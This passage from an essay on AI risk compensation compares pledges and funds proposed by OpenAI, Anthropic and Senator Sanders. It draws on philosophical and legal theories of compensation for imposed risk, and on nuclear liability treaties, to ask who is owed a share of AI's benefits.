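| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, from a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025 | Charity law governs the stake; the $25 billion is an announced commitment | The Foundation's board | Work on disease and AI resilience | Better health and protection against AI's dangers |
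| OpenAI's grants to nonprofits | $40.5 million | Already awarded | OpenAI's nonprofit | US nonprofits | Helping communities adapt to AI |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No sum named | Proposal only | Government | Citizens | Sharing economic growth |
| Sanders's bill | 50% stake in leading AI companies | Binding only if Congress passes it | Government | The American public | Job loss and concentrated wealth |

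*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines how far anyone can hold Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to their stated missions of benefiting humanity. Most of the schemes in the table are narrower than those missions. A fund for Americans leaves out about 24 of every 25 people at risk. Only the Anthropic pledges and the Foundation's $25 billion could pay for much outside the United States, and nobody has promised to spend the money there.

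Most of the schemes respond to lost jobs or unequal wealth, and none compensates people for exposure to catastrophic risk. But AI may also take the export jobs that poorer countries rely on, so a fund justified by job loss would, to be consistent, have to consider workers there too, even if it ignored catastrophic risk.

### Are the pledges insurance against regulation?

The timing of these offers could look suspicious. Anthropic announced its fund just before its share sale, while public reactions to AI were growing more negative, as Rao (2026) observed in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. If giving away 5% of a company persuades voters not to demand a 50% stake, the gift protects shareholders from a much larger loss.

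The timing is weak evidence for this, because a company also has an innocent reason to make a 5% commitment before going public. It is easier to tell investors about the commitment before they buy than to take the 5% from them afterwards. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying, and Amodei has said that governments may need to tax AI companies more heavily, which would be odd if the aim were to avoid taxes. But a fund can be politically useful without lobbying, because charities that hope for a grant may hesitate to criticise the donor.

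Giving shares to a government creates a more direct conflict of interest. If the US government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the treasury $5 billion, or $50 billion with Sanders's 50% stake. The government already has a similar interest through the corporate tax, which takes 21% of profits, and it still regulates banks and drug companies. But a company that spends nearly all its revenue on computing pays little tax, so for now a large shareholding would give the government a much stronger reason than the tax does to regulate the company lightly. A fund that held its shares without voting them, under managers independent of the regulators, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

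Donor control is the other common complaint, and it has a precedent. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes through a limited liability company, the same legal form Anthropic has chosen. They too said it gave them flexibility. The organisation at first supported schools, housing and immigration reform as well as science, but a decade later it had dropped much of that work to concentrate on biology. Medical research is a good cause, but the people who relied on the other programmes had no right to be consulted.

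Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not give outsiders much more power. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive.

OpenAI has faced that test twice. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Two years later, OpenAI replaced its limits on investors' profits because they had become an obstacle to raising money. The Foundation received a valuable stake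 in return, so OpenAI did not simply break its promise. But under OpenAI's mission, the nonprofit was supposed to hold the excess profits for everyone, and the public had no vote on the exchange.

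## What makes a payment compensation for risk

The idea that AI's gains should compensate people for its dangers is about ten years old. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would still share the risk if someone built a superintelligent system. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she receive a "commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

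### The case for a universal share

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask in which direction superintelligence should shift a person's views, whatever those views were before, rather than defending a particular political philosophy. They compare the result to a vector field, which has an arrow at every point, like a map of wind directions. For anyone who cares about fairness, the arrow points towards giving the girl a share, but this argument gives no reason to do so to someone who puts no weight on fairness. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence could arrive this century.

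Bostrom and colleagues recommend that everybody alive when superintelligence arrives, along with anyone else it could harm, get some share of the benefit as compensation for the risk. They call this universal benefit. They name no amount, so "some share" might mean a dollar. "Commensurate" suggests a payment that grows with the risk, and a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, goes further with the phrase "proportional benefit".

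The girl would receive her share only if AI went well, whereas the two kinds of payment in the factory town were a cheque each January and a payment for an explosion. Her share is more like a stake in the bet. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a promise of $1,000 after a success is worth at most $900 to her today, and less if she doubts that the company will keep its word. If she dies of something else first, she gets nothing for the danger she lived with.

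Bostrom and colleagues extend the idea to other dangerous activities. Their Risk Compensation Principle asks policymakers to consider paying people for the probability of harm, especially when full compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the culprit couldn't afford it. They warn that making an activity pay for its risks can shut it down even when it benefits society overall. Suppose a laboratory earns $20 million a year, creates benefits worth $80 million for people who pay nothing for them, and exposes its neighbours to a risk valued at $50 million. If it has to pay for the risk but cannot charge for the benefits, it loses $30 million a year and closes, and society loses a net benefit of $50 million a year.

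They also give reasons for sharing that do not depend on risk. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most people would be wise to agree in advance to share the gains, much as they buy insurance. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000 a year, so even slightly generous governments could end poverty. These reasons would make the girl's share a prudent bargain or a gift, while the argument from risk implies that she is owed it.

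Written out in steps, the argument from risk runs as follows:

1. Imposing a serious risk on people without their consent gives them a claim to something in return.
2. The claim belongs to the people exposed.
3. Paying someone else does not meet the claim.
4. So a repayment must reach the people exposed.

### Does exposure alone create a debt?

People expose one another to risk all the time. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that a right not to be exposed to any risk would have entirely implausible consequences, because modern societies depend on risky technologies. A farmer who drives to market slightly increases the danger to everyone else on the road, and nobody thinks she owes each of them compensation.

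In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem with setting a minimum probability below which a risk creates no claim. People who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain, they have no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for a grave one. A threshold would also be hard to apply to AI because estimates of the risk vary so widely.

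Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, determined who owes compensation by comparing the risks that people impose on each other. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for a collision unless one of them flew carelessly. But a plane can fall on a house, while the house poses no danger to the plane, so the plane's owner owes the householder compensation for a crash, however careful the pilot was. Fletcher called such a risk non-reciprocal. He thought the idea explained many legal rules, such as why people must pay for damage by their wild animals but usually not for damage by their pets.

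AI fits this pattern well. OpenAI and Google endanger each other, as the two pilots do, while the girl in Azerbaijan is like someone on the ground. Even if she started using a chatbot, she would not expose the companies' staff to a comparable risk.

On Fletcher's account, a person can owe compensation for a risk that was worth taking. In one of his cases, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because sailing would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but made the shipping company pay anyway. So a developer could still owe compensation even if it showed that AI does more good than harm. Fletcher contrasts this with an approach that gives the victim nothing if the risk benefited society on balance. A judge who took that approach would first have to decide whether AI's benefits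 to society outweigh its risks.

Fletcher allows for excuses, and developers might claim one by arguing that competition forces them to take risks. One court excused a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although he endangered a crowd of pedestrians. But people who choose dangerous work and know its risks rarely have such an excuse, and the founders of AI companies chose their work. Even when an excuse succeeds, Fletcher thinks the victim keeps her right to compensation and might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

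Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity for its own sake. Slavny argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. This may change the verdict on some accidents, but probably not on AI, because developers can avoid creating the risk while the girl cannot avoid bearing it, and the developers receive far more of the money.

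*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when that right can be overridden. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a polluting factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, strangers could not drive through that person's town. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when each accepts the risk from the others' driving.

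The trades can be indirect. A man may live beside a factory whose goods he never buys, but use goods from a second factory whose neighbours buy from the first. Such a system might still be unjust if some people did all the dangerous work and were barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore allows a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under this rule, the girl has a claim to a fair share of the system's benefits, though not necessarily in cash or from the company that endangers her.

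Others hold that a risk wrongs nobody unless it leads to harm. If a drunk driver passes a sleeping family's house and gets home safely, the family has lost nothing and would not expect compensation. Under Fletcher's principle, too, compensation is due only when the risk injures someone. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's highest court let people whose water a landfill had contaminated recover the cost of regular medical checks, but it gave them nothing for the added risk of disease.

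Hansson answers with the example of an engineer who lets a lorry driver take a heavy load across a bridge that has an even chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but few people would conclude that she did the right thing. This shows that good luck does not make a reckless choice right. One can accept that and still doubt that she owes the driver money.

Nozick gives a better reason to pay people before any harm occurs. He considers whether society should forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor pays the people who are actually hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed. Paying only the injured takes far less administration, and it can be worth about as much to the people exposed. If the factory family promised $5 million to the heirs of anyone killed in an explosion, a resident facing a 1-in-1,000 chance of death could sell that claim to an investor for up to $5,000 a year. But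 an investor would pay nothing for a claim that came due only after human extinction, because the investor would be dead too. Nozick suggests that if no later payment can make up for a death, the next best thing might be to pay everyone at risk.

A sceptic can reply that compensation isn't owed in advance just because nobody could collect it later. Perhaps nobody should impose such a risk at all. Nozick notes that a rule allowing harms only if they are paid for in effect forbids any harm that no one can pay for. But if a society allows the risk and requires payment only after harm occurs, the builder of a machine that might kill everyone will never owe anything for the worst outcome, even though a careless driver has to pay for a dented door.

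Fear of a catastrophe is also a loss, and it comes before any catastrophe does. Nozick imagines a man who learns that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. The money might compensate him for the broken arm, but not for the month he spent afraid. Some people already fear AI in this way. The girl in Azerbaijan has never heard of AI and so doesn't fear it, which means her claim to compensation has to rest on the danger itself.

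People who agreed to the risk have a weaker claim to compensation. An engineer at Anthropic chose to work there, and her salary and shares reward her for taking part, much as a miner's wages include extra pay for danger. Her children made no such choice, so their claim is not weakened in this way. Whether paying people makes it permissible to keep endangering them is a separate question.

### Whose claim it is

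Suppose the factory family agrees that it owes the residents money but sends it to a hospital abroad. The money may do more good there, but the residents can still say that the family has not paid them. The private-law principle of *correlativity* supports them, because under it the person who commits a wrong owes the debt to the person who suffered it. *Compensating for impoverishing injustices of the distant past* makes the same point about democratic legal systems, in which a victim who has suffered serious harm must receive compensation even if the offender is punished.

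A common complaint about AI companies is that they grow rich by endangering people. If a company has done so, that may be a reason to take money from it, but it doesn't determine whether the money should go to the treasury, the poor or anyone else. Correlativity adds a reason to give it to the people endangered. The residents have a special claim to the factory's money because the family endangered them.

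Matching payers to recipients is harder with AI because several companies create the danger together. California's highest court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy but could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers according to their shares of the market. A court or legislature could divide a debt for AI risk in a similar way, though a company's sales are a poor measure of how much danger it adds.

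Theories of corrective justice require wrongdoers to compensate the people they have wronged, while economists often support compensatory remedies because they promote efficiency (Craswell 2003, *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*). The payment to the hospital, like Pigou's tax, could promote efficiency, but the residents would still have received nothing.

Some economists don't require the payment to be made. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Suppose new valves cut the danger of an explosion to a tenth of its current level, so that each resident would accept $500 a year instead of $5,000. The family could pay the whole town $5 million out of its $20 million profit and have $15 million left. The factory therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the family pays nothing.

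Passing the test is good evidence that the factory creates more value than it destroys, but the residents receive nothing unless the family pays them. Goodin (2010) points out in *Theories of compensation* that refusing to pay is itself a decision about who gets what. Nozick similarly concluded that if a society allows aircraft noise near airports because flying is worth more than quiet, the people who benefit should actually compensate the people who live with the noise. The same applies to predictions that AI will make the world rich enough to compensate everyone.

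Goodin also distinguishes two forms of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as when a wheelchair ramp lets a disabled woman keep attending council meetings. Ends-displacing compensation offers new ends in place of the old, as when a widower is given a Mediterranean cruise. The widower might even be as happy as before, but he did not choose the change in his life. For Goodin, ends-displacing compensation is better than nothing, but it cannot justify a policy that deliberately causes the loss.

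Nothing replaces a life, so money for a risk of death seems to offer people something different from what they could lose. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what price would compensate them for moving, 8% said they would not move at any price. Goodin concludes that prevention is better than compensation when people could lose something irreplaceable.

A *risk* of death, however, has a fairly close substitute, which is a lower risk of dying from something else. If AI adds one chance in 1,000 to a woman's risk of dying this year, and a new clinic removes one chance in 1,000, she is about as safe as before. Fletcher described compensation as a surrogate for the right to the same security that others enjoy, whereas the clinic directly provides some of that security. But the clinic cannot make up for the chance that her grandchildren and everyone else will die with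 her.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin tested the link between benefit and compensation with a thought experiment in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot visit or contact them. He flies over and drops 100 cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The other islanders are delighted with their gold, but it does not benefit the injured man.

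The injured islander also gets to keep a cube, and he may well think that $5 million is worth a broken arm. Shiffrin holds that he still has a complaint. A rescuer may break a man's arm to pull him out of a burning car, because doing so saves him from something worse. The islander was in no danger until the plane came, and nobody asked him whether he would accept an injury in exchange for being richer. If Shiffrin is right, AI that saves people from fatal diseases is easier to defend than AI that makes comfortable people wealthier.

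### Has AI already repaid everyone?

The islanders whom the gold missed were in danger too, and they each got $5 million from the same plane. Defenders of AI can similarly argue that the people it endangers also benefit from cheap chatbots, new medicines and economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while customers got most of the rest. If AI follows that pattern, the public will gain far more from using it than from any pledge. A student might value a free tutor on her phone at hundreds of dollars a year, far more than she would get from an equal share of Anthropic's fund.

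Nozick's definition of compensation helps this argument. He holds that something compensates a person for an act if it leaves her at least as well off as she would have been without the act. If AI itself already leaves her that well off, there seems to be no loss left to compensate.

American accident law is more selective about which benefits count. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, reduces damages for a wrongful act only if the act also benefited the same interest of the victim that it harmed. For example, a surgeon who operates without consent can have the damages reduced if the operation improved the patient's health. By that standard, a medicine that AI helped discover could count against a risk to life, but faster email writing could not.

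Even benefits that could compensate for risk may not reach everyone who bears it. Suppose AI adds one in 1,000 to everyone's risk of dying this year. In a German city, it also helps doctors catch cancers early, which lowers a 70-year-old woman's risk by three in 1,000, so she is safer than she would be without AI. A girl in Azerbaijan whose village has no scanner bears the whole added risk. AI lowers the average risk for the two of them, but the girl is still owed compensation.

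Technology tends to get cheaper and spread. Mobile phones reached many villages that never had landlines, and AI diagnosis may spread the same way. But a treatment that arrives in 2040 does nothing for someone who bore the risk and died in 2035.

The credit that developers deserve also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a race to build AI delivers a set of medicines in 2032, and a careful programme would have delivered the same medicines in 2035 at a tenth of the risk. All the race can offer in return for the extra risk is getting the medicines three years sooner. A patient who needs them in 2033 may think that worth the risk, but a healthy child gains little from it.

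Compensation also differs from trade. A customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot presumably values it at more than $20, and she gains the difference. But the company sells the service to earn money and would do so even if AI were perfectly safe. Its motive matters even if she gains, at least because a company can raise the price of a product or withdraw it but cannot simply cancel a debt.

Finally, someone can gain from a risk and still get less than a fair share. Nozick observes that paying a person just enough to leave her no worse off gives the other side all the profit from the exchange. If a developer had needed the girl's permission, she could have held out for more. Hansson would also want her share to be equitable. So AI's benefits could leave her with no net loss but still be less than she could fairly have asked for.

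### Can a gift to a cause repay everyone?

A *public good*, such as clean air, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A donor who cleaned the air over the factory town would benefit every resident without paying any of them directly. Gifts to charitable causes might compensate people for AI risk in the same way, depending on the cause.

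AI safety research comes closest to compensating people for the risk of AI. A method that keeps AI systems under human control lowers the original risk, and it protects people who did not fund it as well as those who did. But a company that studies the dangers of its own products is partly just fixing a problem it created. If it reduces the risk it creates from 10% to 8%, it has not compensated anyone for the remaining 8%. It deserves more credit for work that protects people from its rivals' systems or from natural pandemics, since it did not create those dangers. The public may also gain nothing from better safety methods if the company treats them as a reason to release a more powerful system sooner.

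Alzheimer's research does not change the risk from AI. Its published findings are a public good, but the drugs based on them are not. Lecanemab, which American regulators approved in 2023, went on sale at $26,500 a year. Even a cheap cure would mainly help people who live to old age, and fewer people do in poor countries. A 60-year-old in Boston whose parents both had the disease might prefer this research to any cheque she is likely to get, but most people exposed to AI risk would get a small chance of help, many years from now.

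Preventing malaria does not make AI safer, and most countries have little malaria to prevent. The disease kills about 600,000 people a year, about 95% of them in Africa and most of them young children. For these children, a bed net is the kind of close substitute that Goodin favours, because it makes up for one danger by reducing another. In trials, insecticide-treated nets saved five or six lives a year for every 1,000 children they protected. If AI adds one chance in 1,000 to the yearly risk of dying for both a Malawian child and a French pensioner, a net more than offsets the added risk for the child but does nothing for the pensioner.

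Of the three causes, malaria prevention may well save the most lives per dollar in the near future, which is a good reason for a donor to choose it. A debtor has less freedom, because someone who owes $100 to each of ten people cannot settle the debts by giving $1,000 to the poorest of them. Goodin (2010) explains in *Compensation and redistribution* that compensation usually restores the position people were in before, while redistribution is meant to change it. Giving everything to the poorest creditor might make the distribution fairer, but the other nine would still be owed $100 each.

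Courts sometimes let a debtor pay a cause instead of its creditors. When a company has wronged millions of people by a few cents each, sending out the payments can cost more than they are worth. American courts may then approve a gift to charity under a doctrine called *cy-près* ("as near as possible"). Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a privacy lawsuit brought on behalf of about 129 million people. Lawyers' fees and other costs would have left about four cents for each of them, so the settlement gave the remainder to six organisations that promised to work on internet privacy. Objectors took the case to the Supreme Court, which sent it back in 2019 without deciding whether such settlements are fair. Companies that settle usually admit nothing, which raises the further question of whether money can settle guilt if no one acknowledges a wrong.

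A *cy-près* gift is supposed to serve the interests of the people who had the claim, which is why the money from the Google settlement went to privacy work and not to a malaria charity. Similarly, safety research could stand in for payments to everyone on Earth if those payments were too small or too expensive to deliver. But the people represented in the Google lawsuit could object before a judge approved the settlement. People exposed to AI risk have no such hearing, and the donors choose the cause. If the exposed people chose it through representatives they trusted, even malaria bed nets could count as repayment, because people may spend the money they are owed as they like. However, a majority that voted for bed nets would also be spending the shares of people who wanted cash.

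## Nationality: whether a developer's home country may come first

American politicians on both sides want the American public to share in AI's wealth. Senator Sanders's bill would pay people in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump also has a plan to give citizens part of companies such as OpenAI.

There is a good case for putting a developer's home country first. American taxpayers paid for the military network that grew into the internet, and for decades of university computer science. American courts protect the companies' contracts and patents, without which nobody would pay a trillion dollars for their shares. Congress can also make a company in San Francisco hand over some of those shares, which neither Malawi nor the United Nations can do. A fund for Americans could therefore exist within a few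 years, while a fund for everyone might never be created.

### What citizens owe one another

Many people also think that citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a version of this view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that a state forces its citizens to obey its rules and claims to act in their name, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities those rules produce. Michael Blake had argued similarly in 2001, from the premise that coercion must be justified to the person coerced. A cashier in Ohio must respect an AI founder's property or face arrest, so she can ask American lawmakers why their laws leave her with so much less. A cashier in Azerbaijan lives under other laws, so on Blake's account she can't complain to Americans merely because they are richer, though she can if she is destitute.

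David Miller's argument relies on nationhood rather than coercion. He thinks members of a nation have duties to one another, much as family members do, because they share an identity and a history of making sacrifices for each other.

Cosmopolitan philosophers reply that borders matter less than this. Charles Beitz argued in the 1970s that trade and investment had joined countries in one system of cooperation, so the principles of fair distribution that apply inside a country should also apply between countries. Simon Caney thinks that anyone who objects when a child's prospects depend on her parents' class should also object when they depend on her nationality, since she chose neither. Thomas Pogge argues that the governments of rich countries not only fail to help poor people but also impose rules of trade and finance that foreseeably keep them poor.

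This dispute is mostly about how to share wealth, and it is still unresolved. A claim to compensation for risk does not depend on resolving it. A man may spend his savings on piano lessons for his own daughter and none for the girl next door, but if he breaks the neighbours' window, he cannot make up for it by buying his daughter more lessons. Pogge argues more generally that special relationships can add to what we owe the people close to us, but cannot reduce what we owe everyone else.

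The defenders of partiality accept much of this. Nagel thinks that basic rights against violence, and the duty to rescue people from immediate danger, hold between all people, whether or not they share a state. Miller holds nations responsible for harm they do to outsiders. None of them wrote about AI, and a small chance of catastrophe is not violence in the ordinary sense. Still, their arguments explain why Americans may share a surplus among themselves, but not why Americans should need less justification to endanger a foreigner than to endanger a fellow citizen.

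### Which reasons concern compensation

The taxpayers' claim resembles an investor's. If the factory town's council had helped pay for the tanks, it could fairly ask for some of the profit, but only after the factory had paid the residents what it owed them for the danger. Bankruptcy law likewise puts creditors ahead of shareholders, and in American courts foreign creditors have the same rights as domestic ones.

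Taxpayers elsewhere have also invested in AI. Canadian public money helped keep neural-network research going in Toronto and Montreal when few others would fund it. Taiwanese factories use Dutch machines to make the most advanced chips. A fund that rewarded contributors would therefore owe something to Canadians, though probably less than to Americans.

A company that benefits from American courts and police owes something for them, and its taxes are meant to cover that. Legal protection may even strengthen foreigners' claims. The US government could forbid a dangerous experiment in California, so if it allows one, it shares responsibility for the danger to the girl in Azerbaijan.

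Congress is the obvious collector because it has the power to enforce a scheme, but it need not keep the money. An American court can order an American company to pay a Frenchman. The harder problem is political, because voters might reject a fund that sent 96% of its money abroad. Foreigners may then do better from a fund that pays them a tenth of its income than from a fairer one that never passes. That is a good reason to compromise, but the people left out would still have a claim to a share.

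Anthropic's planned fund shows how the two kinds of payment could be combined. For each $1 trillion of company value, its 5% stake would provide about $6 for each person alive or $145 for each American. If $6 were a fair price for the risk, an American who received $145 would get $6 as compensation and $139 as a citizen's share or a return on her taxes. The additional $139 would not be a reason to value a Malawian's exposure at less than $6.

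Governments sometimes give less weight to harm to foreigners. In 2017 the first Trump administration began counting only climate damage inside the United States, which cut the official cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide to roughly a seventh, though the gas was as harmful as before. If the government assessed AI risk the same way, it would leave out about 96% of the deaths in human extinction, and many reckless projects would look worthwhile.

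### Whether foreigners have the stronger claim

One could even argue that developers owe foreigners more than they owe people at home, who get more of the gains and can vote on the risk.

Suppose everyone would need to be paid $100 a year to accept the added danger. Better medicine gives an average American $70 worth of extra safety, but an average Malawian only $5 worth. If those benefits count toward the payment, the developers still owe the American $30 and the Malawian $95.

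Nationality is only a rough guide to how much each person has received, which is what matters. A fruit picker in California with no health insurance may gain less from AI than a surgeon in Malawi's capital. But nobody could measure that amount for eight billion people, so a scheme might have to use national averages anyway.

The argument from voting is weaker. One vote changes little, and no American election has been a referendum on whether to build superintelligence. An American woman whose candidate promised to stop it and lost has hardly agreed to the risk. Still, she could campaign, and her representatives had some reason to listen. The Malawian had no such chance to influence the decision, so he has a complaint that she lacks.

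I would not take it for granted that money is the right answer to that complaint, though.

If Americans could settle it by paying him more, they would in effect be buying the right to ignore him. Giving him a say in the decision would answer it more directly.

So nationality is no reason to pay foreigners less than citizens for bearing the same danger. If foreigners receive fewer of the benefits, that is a moderate reason to pay them more.

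### Five arguments that do not depend on risk

People at home and abroad might also have a claim to AI's benefits for reasons unrelated to its dangers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the developers that would have to share those benefits.

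Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s a family of London barber-surgeons, the Chamberlens, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that the belt has saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone.

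Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue first from human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, and people may need technology to get adequate food, health care or schooling. They admit that AI is not yet necessary for most of this. They add that the duty falls first on states, on one common view, and that the claim ends once a person's basic needs are met.

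The argument from beneficence has no such upper limit. It holds that if developers can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. But AI is very expensive to build, and some philosophers doubt that morality requires generosity at all. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the sacrifice is small relative to the possible gain. That may be true of letting a clinic in Malawi use an existing model, but it is less obviously true of giving away a large part of a company.

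A third argument is that where a person is born is a matter of luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before five than one born in a rich country. If that is unfair, people with the power to reduce the unfairness should use it, and technology is one of their most powerful means of doing so. Critics can agree that this is unfair and still deny that they must repair an unfairness they did not cause.

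Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI developers rely on logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, and on the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers around the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people who profit from these contributions should give something back. But some people, such as young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, may have contributed nothing. They answer that nobody could trace all the contributions, so it is more practical to let everyone benefit. They also suggest that humanity might own the Earth's natural resources in common, which would give even the islanders a share.

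The last argument is close to those of Beitz and Pogge. The world economy runs on rules that most people never chose and that leave many of them poor. Technology companies profit from this system and can counteract some of its effects. Even so, the main responsibility may lie with rich governments, and philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires between countries.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five arguments together establish that everyone is due something significant in almost any case resembling today's world. They do not say how much. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but they reject a right to keep all the benefits.

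All five arguments would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the imposition of risk only near the end, in a list of further arguments they had no space to develop. An argument from risk would cover some of the people the five miss. An islander who has contributed nothing to AI would still die if it caused human extinction. So would a prosperous Norwegian, whose needs are met and who was lucky in his place of birth. He would get little or nothing under the arguments from human rights and luck, but he has as good a claim to compensation for the danger as anyone.

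### Humanity's knowledge and an American fund

The argument from shared knowledge now appears in American politics. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that developers trained their systems on many generations of books, songs, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He argues that because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", its wealth must benefit humanity.

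Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pay only people in the United States. A yearly dividend of 5% from its $7 trillion fund would give each of them more than $1,000, according to his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The same money divided among everyone alive would come to about $42 each.

Sanders compares his fund to Norway's and Alaska's, which invest money from oil found in their own territory. If the resource behind AI is the knowledge of all humanity, the comparison suggests paying all humanity. Under his plan, an American who had never published a word would get $1,000, while an Indian programmer who helped train these systems by answering strangers' questions online for ten years would get nothing.

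Sanders could answer that he represents Vermont and that Congress can pass laws only for the United States. Other countries could tax the AI companies within their reach, but that would help France, where the companies have many paying customers, more than Malawi, where they have few. He could also defend paying only Americans on other grounds, such as lost jobs or the duties of citizens to one another, but the argument from shared knowledge cannot support a fund that pays only them.

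The bill would do more for foreigners through its control of the companies than through its payments. A public commission would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. If the commission stopped a project that might kill everyone, people in every country would be safer, but it would have less reason to stop a project whose dangers fell mainly abroad.

### Legal precedents for danger that crosses borders

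International law already deals with countries that endanger their neighbours. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay for the damage, although a private company owned the smelter.

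In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted rules on preventing harm that crosses borders. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm and activities that will probably do significant harm. A government must take reasonable care to prevent the harm but need not guarantee that none will occur. The draft is not a binding treaty, and it deals with physical effects, so an engineered virus would fit it better than a financial collapse. It also does not require payment for exposure to risk alone.

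The closest precedent on whether to pay victims abroad comes from nuclear power. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, fallout landed as far away as Wales. The Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing, and British farmers who could not sell their sheep had to rely on their own government.

Under the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, a reactor's operator must pay for damage even if nobody was at fault, and courts may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence. Coverage depends on where the damage happened. According to the explanatory texts of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a citizen of a country outside the convention can claim for an injury in a place that it covers.

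The 1997 version allows exceptions only for countries that have nuclear installations. The reactor's country may exclude damage in such a country if that country has not joined and offers no equivalent protection in return. It may not exclude damage in a country without installations, even one that has never joined. A similar rule for AI might let the United States exclude damage in China until China covered Americans, but it would not let the United States exclude damage in Malawi.

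A second treaty from 1997, the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), adds an international fund. The reactor's country normally has to guarantee the first 300 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or a little over $400 million. If the damage exceeds that, all the member countries contribute. About ten-elevenths of the total is divided according to reactor capacity and the rest according to each country's assessed share of the UN budget, so countries that create more of the danger generally pay more.

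Half of this fund is open to victims in any member country. The other half goes first to victims outside the reactor's country. Suppose the fund holds $200 million, and unpaid claims come to $300 million at home and $100 million abroad. The open half would pay a quarter of every claim, leaving $75 million unpaid abroad. The reserved half would cover all of that and have $25 million left. The U.S. Department of State's analysis of the treaty, *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, says any unused part of the reserve becomes available to victims at home, so they would receive the $25 million. Foreign victims would recover all of their unpaid claims, and victims at home would recover a third of theirs. Without the reserve, both groups would recover half.

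The reserve was mainly a bargain, so it doesn't prove that foreigners have the stronger claim. The IAEA explains that countries without reactors were reluctant to pay into a fund that would mostly help people in the country where the accident happened. Some nuclear countries wanted no reserve, because they thought it broke the rule against discrimination. The compromise was to split the fund in half. The reserve disappears if the reactor's country guarantees at least 600 million special drawing rights on equal terms.

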